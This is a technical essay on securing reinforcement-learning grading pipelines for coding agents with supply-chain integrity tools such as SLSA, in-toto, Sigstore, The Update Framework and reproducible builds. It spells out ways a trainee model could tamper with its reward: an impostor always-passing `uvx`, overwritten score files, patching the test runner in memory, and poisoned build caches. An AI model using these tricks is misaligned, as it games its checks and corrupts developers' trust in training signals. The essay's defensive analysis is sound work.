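# Securing reinforcement learning reward and grading pipelines with software supply chain integrity methods

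## How reward is computed in training, and what tampering means

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt with a number called the reward, and an optimizer adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward behavior more likely. Developers of large language models train coding agents this way. The model is given a software repository containing a bug, works on the code with a shell and an editor, and receives a reward if a set of tests then passes. The scoring program is ordinary software that often runs in the same container the model worked in, and a model that can run commands can sometimes change it.

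Engineers who distribute software have the related problem of checking that nobody altered a package between its author and the machine that installs it. They have built tools for this, including file fingerprints, signatures, signed build records, builds cut off from the network, and public logs. Training differs in that the likely tamperer is the model being trained.

The *trainee* is the model whose weights a training run is updating. The *grader* is the test code, *reward model* (a learned network that outputs a score) or language model acting as judge that turns an attempt into a score. The *grading pipeline* includes the grader, its container, packages, data and configuration, and the record of scores that it passes to the trainer. An *episode*, which many papers call a rollout, is one attempt by the trainee at one task, from first action to score.

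### One episode

Suppose a Python date library raises an error when adding one month to 31 January, and the maintainers want it to return the last day of February instead. A lab turns this bug into a training task in the format of Harbor, a framework for running agents in containers. Harbor's *Task Structure* describes a task as a directory with a plain-text instruction, a configuration file that can name a container image, and a tests folder with a script called `test.sh`.

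The framework starts a fresh container, called the sandbox, where the trainee lists files, opens the date module, edits it, runs the library's existing tests, and edits again. In *LEGO-RL*, which describes one framework for training coding agents, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) timed 3,699 episodes. The mean episode took 920 seconds, including 841 for the agent's work and 36 for grading.

When the trainee stops, Harbor copies the tests folder, which the trainee has not seen, into the container and runs `test.sh`. In Harbor's sample script, the line `uvx pytest /tests/test.py` fetches a test runner and executes the tests. If that command exits with code 0, the usual sign of success, the script writes a 1 to a file called `reward.txt`; otherwise it writes a 0. The framework reads the number and puts it in a data buffer with the tokens the trainee generated. The trainer takes batches from the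 buffer, updates the weights and sends the new weights to the servers that run the next episodes. Du and colleagues, who call the test program the verifier, conclude that the learning signal is "only as trustworthy as the sandbox and the verifier".

Suppose that in one episode the trainee fails to fix the bug but leaves a two-line script, also named `uvx`, in a directory that the shell searches before it reaches the real program. The script always exits with code 0. Harbor copies in the hidden tests, `test.sh` calls the fake `uvx`, and a 1 goes into `reward.txt`, even though no test ran and the trainee never touched a test file or the reward file. This attack requires a shared container and write access to the right directory. Harbor has optional settings that run the trainee and the tests under different user accounts, and its current documentation also mentions separate verifiers, so a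 careful task author can prevent this particular attack.

### The parts that could change

The score in the date-library task depends on more than the tests. Two of the parts below do not occur in tasks graded by tests alone, but they are common elsewhere.

| Part | In the date-library task | A change that would raise the score |
|---|---|---|
| Grader code | `test.sh` and the checks in `test.py` | Delete the check on February |
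| Container image | The image that the configuration file names | Put the impostor `uvx` in the image, so that every episode starts with it |
| Packages | The test runner and its dependencies | Supply a test runner that always reports success |
| Reward model weights | None; common in training on human preferences | Swap in weights that favor the trainee's style |
| Judge prompt | None; a variant could ask a language model to rate readability | Add an instruction to give full marks |
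| Evaluation data | The input dates and expected answers | Change an expected answer to match the wrong output |
| Stored score | `reward.txt`, then the entry in the data buffer | Overwrite 0 with 1 |

Harbor's sample files show how loosely a task can specify some of these inputs. The configuration identifies its image by a tag, a label that the owner can later point at a different image. The script installs `pytest` without specifying a version, so the version it gets depends on what the package index serves that day. Language model judges add further inputs. A task that uses Rewardkit, Harbor's library of grading criteria, can call a model and supply an access key through the grader's configuration.

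The trainee can most easily reach the files in the sandbox, where its commands run. The data buffer and the reward model's weights are usually on other machines, so it would need a leaked credential or an open network path to reach them. The image and the packages are easier targets for a dishonest employee or someone who has hijacked a package account.

### Hacking and tampering

*Reward hacking* is a broader term than tampering. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) defines reward hacking as finding an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. It sorts cases into two overlapping groups, those where the scoring rule rewards the wrong thing and those where the agent exploits a gap in the environment. For example, a model in training might hard-code the right answer for 31 January and leave every other month broken. If the hidden tests check only that date, the model is hacking the reward, even though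 it edited only the file it was supposed to edit.

*Reward tampering* is reward hacking that changes the grader, its inputs or the recorded score. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) limits the term to inappropriate influence on the reward process itself, which excludes "gaming" a reward function that stays intact. In the first of the paper's two types of tampering, the agent alters the program that computes the reward, or the program's output. In the second, it corrupts the information the program receives about the world. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) compares tampering to an employee hacking the payroll system to add a zero to their monthly salary.

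The distinction matters because integrity checks detect only tampering. A trainee that hard-codes an answer leaves every file in the grading pipeline unaltered, so the checks find nothing. The same is true of a trainee that reads the fix out of the repository's version history, which Du and colleagues observed alongside plain edits to test files. Integrity checks also miss graders that were wrong from the start, because a signature on a faulty grader is still valid. In about 2.5% of the tasks that Du and colleagues inspected, the test logic applied the reference fix itself, so the reward was positive regardless of the agent's work.

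Tampering is harder to define for the grader's inputs. The trainee's patch is an input that the trainee is supposed to change. But if the trainee types "17 passed" into a log without running anything, and a judge reads that log, the judge has been given a false input. Comparing files with known-good copies does not help, because nobody can publish the correct fingerprint of a patch or a log in advance. A stronger property seems to be needed, which Ghosh (2026) calls *reward integrity* in *Signed RL Environments*. It means that the trainee is rewarded only for what it did, and that the grader checks each requirement against evidence the trainee cannot write.

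### Why the trainee needs no motive

The trainee can act as an adversary without having a plan, because the update rule does not depend on intent. Most training of this kind uses policy-gradient methods, whose key idea, as OpenAI's *Vanilla Policy Gradient* explains, is to raise the probability of actions that lead to higher return and lower the probability of the rest. The trainer receives a 1 whether the impostor `uvx` is a deliberate forgery or an accidental leftover. For example, a trainee working through a long chain of commands might wrap `uvx` so that a failure does not abort the chain, and then leave the wrapper in place.

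How hard does that 1 push? A common recipe is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. As Rane, Tyagi and Manry (2026), in *OR Else*, set it out, the trainer samples several attempts at the same task and compares each score with the rest of its group. The result is the *advantage* of attempt $i$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the attempt's reward, $\bar{r}$ is the group's mean reward and $\sigma$ is the group's standard deviation, with a tiny constant to prevent division by zero. A positive advantage makes the attempt's tokens more probable, and a negative one makes them less so. Every token the trainee generated in the episode gets the same advantage, so the harmless file listing gets as much credit as the command that planted the impostor.

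Du and colleagues used groups of eight. Say that eight episodes attempt the date task, seven fail honestly, and the eighth contains the impostor and scores 1. The mean is 1/8, or 0.125. The population standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{8}\cdot\tfrac{7}{8}} \approx 0.3307,$$

the figure that *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also gives for one success in eight. The forged episode therefore gets (1 − 0.125)/0.3307, about +2.65. Each honest failure gets (0 − 0.125)/0.3307, about −0.38.

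Without the forgery, all eight episodes would have scored 0, every advantage would have been 0, and the group would have had no effect on the weights. With it, the group's only training signal favors the forgery. Hard tasks produce many groups that would otherwise score all zeros. When Du and colleagues screened their candidate tasks with another model, it never solved 72.7% of them. They dropped those tasks to avoid wasting computation, which probably also removed many of the tasks where a lone forgery would be reinforced most strongly.

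In general, if $k$ of $N$ episodes score 1, each of those gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(N-k)/k}$ and each of the others gets $-\sqrt{k/(N-k)}$. So once seven of the eight episodes contain a forgery, each forgery gets only +0.38, while the one honest failure gets −2.65. Once all eight do, every advantage is 0 again, so the group neither strengthens nor weakens the habit of forging.

These figures use the population standard deviation. With the sample standard deviation, they become +2.47 and −0.35. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares two variants. Dr. GRPO omits the division by the standard deviation, which leaves +0.875 and −0.125. DAPO skips groups in which all scores are equal, which makes no difference here because the forgery has made them unequal. The signs are the same in every case. The calculation does not show how many forgeries it takes to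 form a habit. GRPO also clips its updates, which removes the incentive to move a token's probability further once it has moved far enough in the favored direction.

Anthropic wrote in 2024 that a model must know it is in training even to consider reward tampering, which may be true of deliberate tampering. Everitt and colleagues were less sure that tampering needs advanced reasoning, and remarked that competence often comes before comprehension. People designing checks don't need to resolve this disagreement, because a stray wrapper script and a planned forgery receive the same reward, +2.65.

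### Noticing a change and preventing one

Locking the tests is an obvious and worthwhile remedy, but the impostor `uvx` got past the tests without editing them. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes a testbed in which the model under training could overwrite its own test function with print statements that always pass. The researchers granted this access deliberately and do not present it as typical of production systems. They note that restricting permissions on the tests is generally simpler than the intervention on the model's internals that they were studying.

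A *tamper-proof* part would be impossible to change. *Tamper Evidence*, an encyclopedia entry about computing devices, reports that engineers who build such devices regard the word as "merely an aspiration". A more modest goal is a *tamper-evident* part, which somebody may be able to change, but not without a checker noticing. Tamper-evident designs rely mainly on three tools.

A cryptographic *hash* function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the *digest*. NIST, the US standards agency, expects it to be infeasible to find two inputs with the same digest. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) explains that someone who has a file's digest on a piece of paper can fetch the file by any unreliable route, recompute the digest and compare the two. This check protects `test.py` only if the trainee can't change the stored digest, because a trainee that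 can rewrite both will pass the comparison.

A signer uses a private key to create a *digital signature* for a piece of data. Anyone with the matching public key can then verify who signed the data and that it has not changed since. NIST's *digital signature* entry calls these properties origin authentication and data integrity. A trainee that obtains the private key can produce signatures as valid as the lab's.

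An *attestation* is a signed statement about an artifact. SLSA's *Software attestations*, part of a framework for supply chain security, divides the statement into a subject (which artifact, usually identified by digest) and a predicate (what the signer asserts about it, such as the build command and dependencies). With a bare signature, the signer and verifier must agree beforehand on what it means. Remote attestation, a term from trusted computing, is a different concept.

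*Provenance* is the record of an artifact's sources, builder, inputs and build steps. A *hermetic build* can use only its declared inputs and has no network access. A *reproducible build* gives the same output, bit for bit, whenever someone repeats it with the same inputs. A *transparency log* is an append-only record in which readers can detect whether an entry was later removed or altered.

No choice of algorithm removes certain limits on detection. In *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, Schneier and Kelsey designed a log for a machine that an attacker might capture. Once attackers control the machine, they can make it log whatever they want. Cryptography can protect only the entries made before that moment, and even then a deletion is noticed only if the machine eventually communicates with a trusted one. In the date task, the 1 in `reward.txt` is already false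 when `test.sh` writes it, so if the framework signs the file a millisecond later, the signature is valid but the score is still false. The check also has to happen before the weight update. Otherwise, the forged score has already shaped the model, and the lab has to go back to an earlier copy of the weights.

In the forged episode, a checker would find that the digests of `test.sh`, `test.py` and the image all match and that the image's attestation verifies, because the impostor program appeared only after the container had started. Comparing the container's program directories with the original image just before grading would expose the impostor, and running the tests in a fresh container would leave it behind. Both defenses depend on software and people outside the trainee's reach: the software that runs the containers, the operating system under it, the program that does the comparing,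 and the people who hold the signing keys. Security engineers call the parts of a system that must work correctly and stay uncompromised for its guarantees to hold the *trusted computing base*. Evaluating any method borrowed from the software supply chain therefore means asking which changes to which parts a checker would notice, and who or what must be trusted for that to hold.

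## What signatures, provenance records and public logs can establish

### Pinning by digest

The date-library task names its container image by a tag, which the owner can point to a different image. SLSA describes this as normal in software distribution. A registry maps a changeable package name to a fixed artifact, and whoever can alter the mapping decides what users install. *Pinning by digest* prevents such a change from affecting the task. The task author replaces the tag in the configuration with the image's SHA-256 digest, and the software that starts the container rejects any image with a different digest. The registry can still fail to deliver the image, but it can't substitute another one undetected.

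Packages, source code and a reward model's weights file can also be pinned by digest. `test.sh` could specify an exact version of `pytest`, with digests for it and all its dependencies, or the author could install the test runner in the image so that the image's digest covers it too. In Git, a commit identifier is already a digest of the content. Branch names and tags are less reliable references because a branch moves with every commit and people can move tags.

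A digest only identifies a sequence of bytes. If an employee builds a doctored image on a laptop and puts its digest in the configuration, the digest check will always pass. Labs that train on thousands of tasks probably update their pins with a script, which will pin doctored images too unless it also checks evidence of where each image came from.

### Attestations and layouts

Attestations can supply that evidence. SLSA recommends a format from in-toto, a framework that Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues (2019) introduced in *in-toto*. In-toto's *Statement layer specification* allows one statement to list several artifacts as its subject. A separate field gives the type of the predicate, which is the claim about those artifacts, so that a checker can interpret it. An outer envelope carries the signature.

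Checkers match the subject by digest alone, so giving a doctored image the name of a good one does not transfer the attestation. A statement may list several digests of the same artifact, computed with different algorithms, and a match on any one is enough. A checker that accepts a broken old algorithm alongside SHA-256 therefore provides only the old algorithm's protection.

Several people or services handle a grader before it runs, and an attacker might alter it between steps. The tool in-toto covers the whole sequence with a *layout*, a file in which the project's owner lists the steps and who may carry out each one. The *in-toto security self-assessment* from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts in-toto, explains that the layout also defines how the artifacts of one step connect to those of the next. Whenever someone performs a step, in-toto records the command and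 the related files, according to its README, *in toto*. The person or service that performed the step signs this record, which is called a *link*.

For the date task, a layout might require that a named maintainer write `test.py` and that the lab's build service then pack it into an image. The maintainer's link contains the digest of the finished file, and the build service's link contains the digest of the file it received. If somebody deletes the check on February between the two steps, the digests differ and verification fails, even though both signatures are valid. But if the maintainer deletes the check while writing the file, the digests match. According to CNCF, in-toto does not aim to provide advice on how to perform each step or rules for securing it.

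The evidence that layouts work is retrospective. Torres-Arias and colleagues demonstrated in-toto on 30 supply chain compromises that had affected hundreds of millions of users. The demonstration is a fair test of whether layouts fit the attacks people carry out, but it can't show what an attacker would do after studying the layout.

### What a provenance record contains

SLSA provenance is one type of predicate, and it describes a build. A simplified record for the date task's image, with invented values, might look like this:

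```
subject:                  date-grader image, sha256 9f2c...
predicateType:            SLSA provenance, version 1
predicate:
  buildType:              container image from a repository
  externalParameters:     repository = lab/date-graders, ref = main
  resolvedDependencies:   lab/date-graders at commit 7b1e...
                          Python base image, sha256 c04d...
  builder.id:             the lab's build service
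```

The *external parameters* are the values that the person or program requesting the build can choose. SLSA treats them as untrusted, so a checker has to compare them with expected values and should reject any it does not recognize. If someone requests a build with an extra parameter that leaves out the February check, the checker should reject the image because the parameter is unfamiliar. The *builder* entry represents the build platform and everything else a checker must trust to believe the record, including the people who administer the platform.

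Even at its highest build level, SLSA requires only a best effort at completeness in the list of dependencies, so the record may omit a package that the build script downloads partway through. In the date task, `test.sh` fetches `pytest` when it runs, after the build has finished, so even a complete record for the image would not cover the test runner.

### The build levels

How much a provenance record can be trusted depends on who wrote it and who could have interfered. SLSA 1.2 grades this on a scale called the Build Track.

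| Build level | Requirement | What forging the record takes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | There is no record to forge |
| 1 | The build platform generates provenance, which may be unsigned and incomplete | Almost nothing |
| 2 | A hosted platform generates and signs the provenance itself | A deliberate attack, which may be easy |
| 3 | The platform also isolates runs from one another and keeps the signing key away from the build steps | Exploiting a vulnerability that is beyond most adversaries |

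The two additions at Level 3 matter a good deal if a lab uses the same build service for grader images and for compiling the trainee's code. Build services often cache intermediate results to save time. If the trainee's build could write to the cache that the grader's build reads, it could leave a doctored copy of the test runner there, and the next grader image would include it. The provenance would still name the right repository and builder, with a valid signature. Level 3 forbids this by requiring a build's output to be the same whether or not the platform uses the cache. It also requires that each build start in a new environment and that overlapping runs be unable to touch each other's memory.

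At Level 3, the platform's control software holds the signing key, because a build executes scripts supplied by the platform's users, and a script that could read the key could sign any record. The control software must also generate or verify the fields of the record, with a few exceptions, such as letting build steps report the digests of their own outputs.

Level 3 does not require a hermetic build, so the build may still download files from the network. It also does not cover a compromise of the build platform itself. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders installed an implant on the company's build platform that inserted malicious code during each build. Enyedi (2026), in *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age*, reports that roughly 18,000 organizations downloaded the resulting updates through the company's signed distribution channel. The signatures were genuine because the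 company signed the software after the intruders had changed it. SLSA addresses this risk by having platforms assessed before they are trusted, but it lets operators assess themselves, so a Level 3 label may rest on the operator's own answers to a questionnaire.

### Reviewed source

A secure builder will still produce valid provenance for an image built from a bad commit. SLSA 1.2 therefore adds a Source Track, which grades how a revision entered the repository. Source Level 1 requires version control. At Source Level 2, the hosting system preserves the branch's history and issues signed evidence of who changed what and when. Source Level 3 adds continuous enforcement of the organization's own rules, such as a rule that tests must pass before a merge. If someone switches a rule off, even briefly, the organization can claim continuous enforcement only from a later revision. Source Level 4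 requires two trusted people to agree to every change on a protected branch.

The hosting system signs a summary of all this for each revision. A checker can take the commit identifier from the image's provenance, fetch the summary for that commit, and confirm that it lists the level the lab requires.

SLSA Source Level 4 allows an organization to permanently exempt a "trusted robot" from two-party review. The exception is intended for programs such as Dependabot, which proposes updates to dependencies, and it requires that nobody can unilaterally influence the robot's identity or codebase. A coding agent's behavior also depends on its weights, which the definition doesn't mention. If a lab gave this exception to an agent running on the model being trained, or on an earlier copy of it, the agent could merge changes to its own grader, and the repository might still qualify for Source Level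 4.

A record of two approvals proves that two people approved a change, but not that they understood it. Enyedi describes the backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression library on which nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages depend. A contributor slowly won the maintainers' trust, gained commit access, and hid the malicious payload in test files. Reviewers tend to skim test data, which in a grading pipeline helps determine the reward.

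### Keys that last for minutes

Every signature so far relies on a private key that someone has to store. A key that sits on a server for years gives a thief years in which to find it. Sigstore, which Newman, Meyers and Torres-Arias (2022) proposed in *Sigstore*, instead ties each signature to an account that the signer already has. When the lab's build service signs a provenance record with Sigstore, it goes through these steps:

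1. The service creates a key pair in memory. The private key never reaches a disk.
2. It gets a token from an identity provider, a service such as Google or GitHub that vouches for accounts. Automated jobs can have identities of their own.
3. It sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token, enters a certificate in a public log and returns it. The certificate ties the key to the identity and soon expires.
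4. The service signs the record with the private key.
5. It uploads the signature and the certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's log of signatures, which returns a signed timestamp.

A checker later confirms that Fulcio issued the certificate, that the certificate names the expected identity, that the signature matches the record, and that the timestamp falls within the certificate's short life. According to Sigstore's *Threat Model*, this establishes that someone who could authenticate as that identity made the signature at that time. It doesn't show that this person should have signed the artifact, or that the artifact is any good. The checker also needs a policy that names the acceptable signers, because without one it would accept a signature from anyone with an account at a supported provider.

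Short-lived keys reduce the risk from key theft, but the identity tokens used to obtain certificates still need protection. If the trainee's sandbox contains a token for the build service's identity, perhaps because someone reused a container configuration, the trainee can request a certificate and sign a false record that passes every signature check. The certificate will appear in Fulcio's log, but according to Sigstore's *Security model*, Fulcio does not monitor that log for misuse. The owners of an identity have to look for certificates they did not request.

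Sigstore has also offered little choice of algorithm. Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026) describes a deliberate decision to hard-code one signature scheme, ECDSA on the P-256 curve, with SHA-256 as the hash function throughout most of the system. Trail of Bits has now made the permitted algorithms configurable and implemented two schemes designed to resist quantum computers. The choice of algorithm hardly matters for a check made minutes after signing, but it matters more for an audit of a training run many years later.

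### Old versions with valid signatures

Suppose the lab's grader image lacked the February check until a maintainer added it last Tuesday. The old image still has a valid signature, correct provenance and a reviewed source revision. An attacker who gets the old image back into use restores the loophole without forging anything. Security engineers call this a *rollback attack*. A pin prevents it as long as the pin is current, so whatever distributes the pins must keep them up to date.

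The Update Framework, a specification for software update systems, deals with rollback by signing statements about what is current. It divides the work among four roles, each with its own keys:

- The *targets* role signs a numbered list of files with their digests.
- The *snapshot* role signs a record of which version of each list is the latest, which stops an attacker from combining lists that never existed together.
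- The *timestamp* role frequently signs a short statement containing the snapshot's digest and an expiry date.
- The *root* role signs the list of keys that count for the other roles.

Each role can require several signatures, so that a single stolen key is not enough to sign for that role. The root keys should stay offline. The timestamp key has to be online, but an attacker who steals only that key gains little.

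Suppose version 41 of the list names the old image and version 42 names the corrected one. A checker that has already accepted version 42 rejects version 41. An attacker might instead withhold new lists, which is known as a *freeze attack*. The expiry date limits how long this can work, because the checker stops with an error once the last timestamp statement it received has expired.

The specification has the checker compare the version number of new metadata with that of the metadata it trusted before, "if any", so the check depends on stored metadata. This could easily go wrong in training. A checker that runs in the sandbox starts each episode with empty storage, so it has nothing to compare and will accept version 41 until the old timestamp expires. If timestamps last a day, the lab could train on the faulty grader for up to a day. The lab should therefore store the trusted metadata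 outside the sandbox, where it persists between episodes and the trainee can't erase it.

### Proving that an entry is in a log

Sigstore's logs, like most transparency logs, use a *Merkle tree*, which lets a checker confirm that an entry is present without downloading the whole log. The RFC Editor's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, a 2021 specification for logs of website certificates, defines the tree exactly. The log hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one digest remains, called the *root*, which the log's operator signs.

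Take a log with eight entries, $d_1$ to $d_8$, in which $d_3$ is the attestation for the date task's image. Write $H$ for the hash function and $\|$ for joining two strings end to end. The checker has $d_3$ and the signed root, and the log sends three digests as a proof: $h_4$, which is the hash of the neighboring entry, $h_{1\text{-}2}$, which covers the first pair, and $h_{5\text{-}8}$, which covers the entire second half. The checker then computes

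$$
\begin{aligned}
h_3 &= H(\texttt{00} \,\|\, d_3)\\
h_{3\text{-}4} &= H(\texttt{01} \,\|\, h_3 \,\|\, h_4)\\
h_{1\text{-}4} &= H(\texttt{01} \,\|\, h_{1\text{-}2} \,\|\, h_{3\text{-}4})\\
\text{root} &= H(\texttt{01} \,\|\, h_{1\text{-}4} \,\|\, h_{5\text{-}8})
\end{aligned}
$$

and compares the result with the signed root. If they match, $d_3$ is in the log. To fake a proof for an entry that isn't there, an attacker would need two inputs with the same digest. The bytes `00` and `01` keep entries and pairs distinct, so that nobody can pass off an internal pair of digests as an entry.

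The proof contains one digest for each level of the tree, so doubling the number of log entries adds one digest. A log with 1,048,576 ($2^{20}$) entries has 20 levels, so with 32-byte SHA-256 digests the proof takes 20 × 32 = 640 bytes. Checking it requires 21 short hash computations, which take negligible time compared with running the tests.

A similar proof shows that nobody has altered or deleted earlier entries in the log. Suppose the checker saved the root, $h_{1\text{-}4}$, when the log had four entries. The log now has eight, and the operator sends the single digest $h_{5\text{-}8}$. The checker combines it with the saved root, as in the last line above, and should get the new root. If the operator had altered or deleted any of the first four entries, the result would not match the new root. In general, such a proof takes at most one digest more than the number of levels, or 21 digests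 (672 bytes) for the larger log.

A log's mathematical proofs don't stop a dishonest operator from keeping two versions and showing them to different readers. Each version passes every test, so readers can detect this only by comparing the root hashes they received. Sigstore relies on independent monitors to make this comparison. IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft standard for website certificates, goes further by having each certificate include signatures from other parties who check the log.

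The other gap is the delay between submitting an entry and its appearance in the log. A Certificate Transparency log responds to a submission with a signed promise to include the entry within a fixed period, but the specification sets no upper limit on that period. A trainer that accepts the promise might update the weights before anyone can see the entry, so it should request the proof of inclusion.

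A lab may not want to publish its graders, since a public test file could end up in training data. The log needs only the digest of each attestation, so the graders can stay private. If the lab runs the log itself, it needs someone outside the training team to keep copies of the roots. Otherwise one administrator could rewrite both the log and every saved root.

### The check before grading

A single check on the date task can combine these mechanisms. Suppose a program on a separate machine performs the check after the trainee stops and before `test.sh` runs. The program computes the image's digest and compares it with the pin, verifies the signature on the provenance, and confirms that the provenance is about that digest. It looks up the builder in the lab's list of trusted builders, which gives the highest level at which the lab trusts each one. It compares the repository and the other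 external parameters with their expected values and fetches the summary for the source revision. Finally, it checks that its metadata is current and requests a proof of inclusion from the log.

| Check | An alteration it exposes | An alteration it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Image digest | Someone moves the tag to an image that contains the impostor `uvx` | The trainee puts the impostor in the running container |
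| Signature on the provenance | Someone edits the record after the build | Someone signs a false record with a stolen identity token |
| Expected builder | An employee builds the image on a laptop | An intruder controls the build service |
| Reviewed source revision | Someone builds from a private copy of the repository, without the February check | Two reviewers approve a wrong expected answer |
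| Current metadata | An attacker supplies last week's image | An attacker withholds an update until the metadata expires |
| Log entry | Someone signs a record and keeps it out of the log | Someone logs a false record and nobody looks |

The checks partly make up for one another's weaknesses. For example, someone who steals a token can sign a false record, but the image won't pass unless that record is in the log, where the token's owner may see it. Even together, the six checks don't catch the impostor that the trainee leaves in the running container, because they cover only the image.

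A failed check must also stop the reward. The Update Framework lets the system using it decide how to respond to errors, which is sensible for software updates because an application can keep running its current version. In training, if a checker only logs a warning and passes the score along, the trainee still learns from that score.

### Between the check and the grade

Security engineers call the interval between verifying something and relying on it the gap between *time of check* and *time of use*. If a framework verifies the image only when it starts the container, the gap includes all of the trainee's work, which averaged 841 seconds in Du and colleagues' measurements. Checking just before grading shortens the gap but doesn't close it. The Update Framework keeps a downloaded file away from the application until the file is verified, then copies it to a location the application chooses,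 but doesn't protect it after that. If that location is inside the trainee's sandbox, a background process that the trainee left running could overwrite `test.py` after the check and before `pytest` reads it.

The framework can close most of this gap by discarding the sandbox and starting a new container from the pinned image. It can then copy in only the trainee's changes to the library and put the tests where the library's code has no permission to write. Neither the background process nor the fake `uvx` carries over to the new container.

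A change in memory is harder to rule out. `test.py` has to import the date library to test it, and the trainee wrote part of that library. In Python, imported code runs in the same process as the code that imports it and can replace functions there. The trainee could add a few lines to the date module that replace the test runner's function for recording failures with one that records passes. Those lines would take effect when the tests begin, after every check has succeeded. The image, its provenance and its log entry would all be genuine, and recomputing the digests afterward wouldn't detect this because the grader's files never changed. The new container doesn't help either, because the trainee's patch has to go into it.

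The grader can avoid this by running the trainee's code in a separate process. It sends that process "31 January plus one month", reads back a date, and compares that date with the expected one itself. The trainee's code then controls only its answer. Signatures and logs cannot substitute for this design choice.

### Conditions on the guarantees

The evidence for these mechanisms consists mostly of specifications and the reasoning behind them. They support the conclusion that, if an attacker cannot reach the signing keys, the builder or the checker, an image that passes was built by the expected service from a reviewed revision, except for any dependencies missing from the record. The Merkle proof holds as long as SHA-256 is secure. Whether an attacker can reach the keys, builder or checker depends on the particular lab's machines and permissions, so it can't be determined from a specification.

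According to Sigstore's analysis of its own components, an attacker who controls Fulcio can issue certificates for any identity and use them to sign any software. Recovery then depends on a set of root keys, which Sigstore divides among five people at different companies and universities. An attacker who controls one signer's account can sign whatever that account is authorized to sign.

The condition on the checker is the one a training framework is most likely to break by accident, because it is convenient to run the checker as one more script in the sandbox. A trainee that can edit the list of trusted builders can add its own builder. It may not need to, because the trick that worked on `uvx` also works on a checker.

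## Hermetic and reproducible builds of grader code

Even at SLSA's highest build level, the provenance record for the date task's image may omit a package that the build script downloads during the build. Four terms describe stricter kinds of build that leave less room for such gaps, but not everyone defines them the same way. In *Reproducible, Verifiable, Verified Builds* (2018), for instance, a build counts as "verified" if it compares its source code with what was expected. The definitions below follow SLSA.

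### Four properties of a build

| Property | Meaning | What it rules out for the date task's grading image | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned dependencies | Every build runs on exactly the same listed inputs | The package index supplies a different `pytest` from the one the author tested | A build step downloads something that is not on the list |
| Hermetic | The author declares all inputs in advance by fixed reference, and the build steps have no network access | An installer fetches an extra plugin partway through | A declared input is bad, or the build machine alters the output |
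| Reproducible | Repeating the build with the same inputs gives the same output, bit for bit | Nothing by itself, but it makes a comparison meaningful | Nobody repeats the build |
| Verified reproducible | Two or more independent build platforms get the same output | One compromised build machine adds the impostor `uvx` | The source is bad, or the builders share a weakness |

A build can be reproducible without being hermetic. Solarin (2026), in *It's Not Just Timestamps*, describes a recipe that specifies its base image by digest, installs version 3.0.0 of the web library Flask, and produces the same image twice. The recipe downloads Flask from the package index, along with whatever versions of Flask's dependencies the index offers that day, so a build next month could differ.

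A hermetic build can also fail to be reproducible. The package manager Nix builds each package in a sandbox where undeclared dependencies are unavailable. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann rebuilt 709,816 historical Nix packages for *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (2025) and got identical files for 69% to 91% of them, depending on the year. About 15% of the mismatches came from build dates embedded in the output. A sandbox that keeps out undeclared files can still let a build record the time or write its results in the order that parallel jobs finish.

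Comparing builds can catch an attack that signatures miss. *Reproducible Builds* (Lamb and Zacchiroli, 2021) describes a procedure in which several builders each compile the same source and announce the digest of the result. Users compare the digest of their downloaded copy with the announced digests and refuse to run the software if they differ. In the date task, suppose an intruder controls the lab's build service and adds the impostor `uvx` to every image. The service still signs the image and its provenance, but two rebuilders on separate machines get a different digest from the same commit, so the lab can stop the run before grading any episodes. To avoid detection, an intruder like the one at SolarWinds would have to compromise the rebuilders as well.

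### Why SLSA dropped its top level

SLSA's first draft had a fourth level, at which its *Requirements* made hermetic builds mandatory and reproducible builds "REQUIRED unless there is a justification". The reproducibility requirement was weak in practice because a build service could pass on the author's claim of reproducibility without testing it.

SLSA version 1.0 left hermetic builds for later. The project explained that the deferred requirements would probably have needed incompatible changes, and that a small, stable specification was more valuable. Version 1.2 says that pinned dependencies, hermetic builds, complete dependency lists and reproducible builds "may or may not" become part of a future Build Level 4.

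SLSA accepts verified reproducible builds as one way of meeting its requirements, and gives four reasons for not demanding them:

- They do not address bad source, bad dependencies or tampering during distribution.
- The rebuilders must be truly independent. If they all run the same pipeline software, one vulnerability can compromise them all.
- Some builds are hard to make reproducible.
- For closed-source software, the owner must either show the source to outsiders or maintain several independent rebuilders in-house, which is likely to be too expensive.

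The objection about cost seems weaker for graders than for commercial software. A test container is usually small, so rebuilding it on a second machine takes little computing time. Giving that machine its own administrators, credentials and software takes more. The objection about bad source applies in full, because a test file with a wrong expected answer will produce the same wrong image on every machine.

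### How often builds match

A mismatch is a useful warning of tampering only if untampered builds nearly always match. Lamb and Zacchiroli reported that over 95% of the more than 30,000 packages in the development branch of Debian, a Linux distribution, could be built reproducibly in 2021. Reaching that level took seven years. Debian's test system builds each package twice, setting the second machine's clock 18 months ahead and varying more than 30 other conditions.

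Container images built from ordinary Dockerfiles, Docker's build recipes, are much less reproducible. Solarin sampled 2,000 GitHub repositories with Dockerfiles and built working images from 1,123 of them. Only 30 of those, or 2.7%, produced the same image twice. Standardizing the timestamps made another 209 match, but 884, or 78.7%, still differed, often because the image contained system logs or leftover caches. Solarin built both copies on the same platform, so someone rebuilding on different hardware would probably get even fewer matches.

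If a lab had 1,000 grading images built with the same practices as Solarin's sample, about 787 would still fail to match after it standardized the timestamps, for reasons unrelated to tampering. One doctored image would not stand out among them. At Debian's rate, there would be about 50 mismatches, which engineers could investigate one by one.

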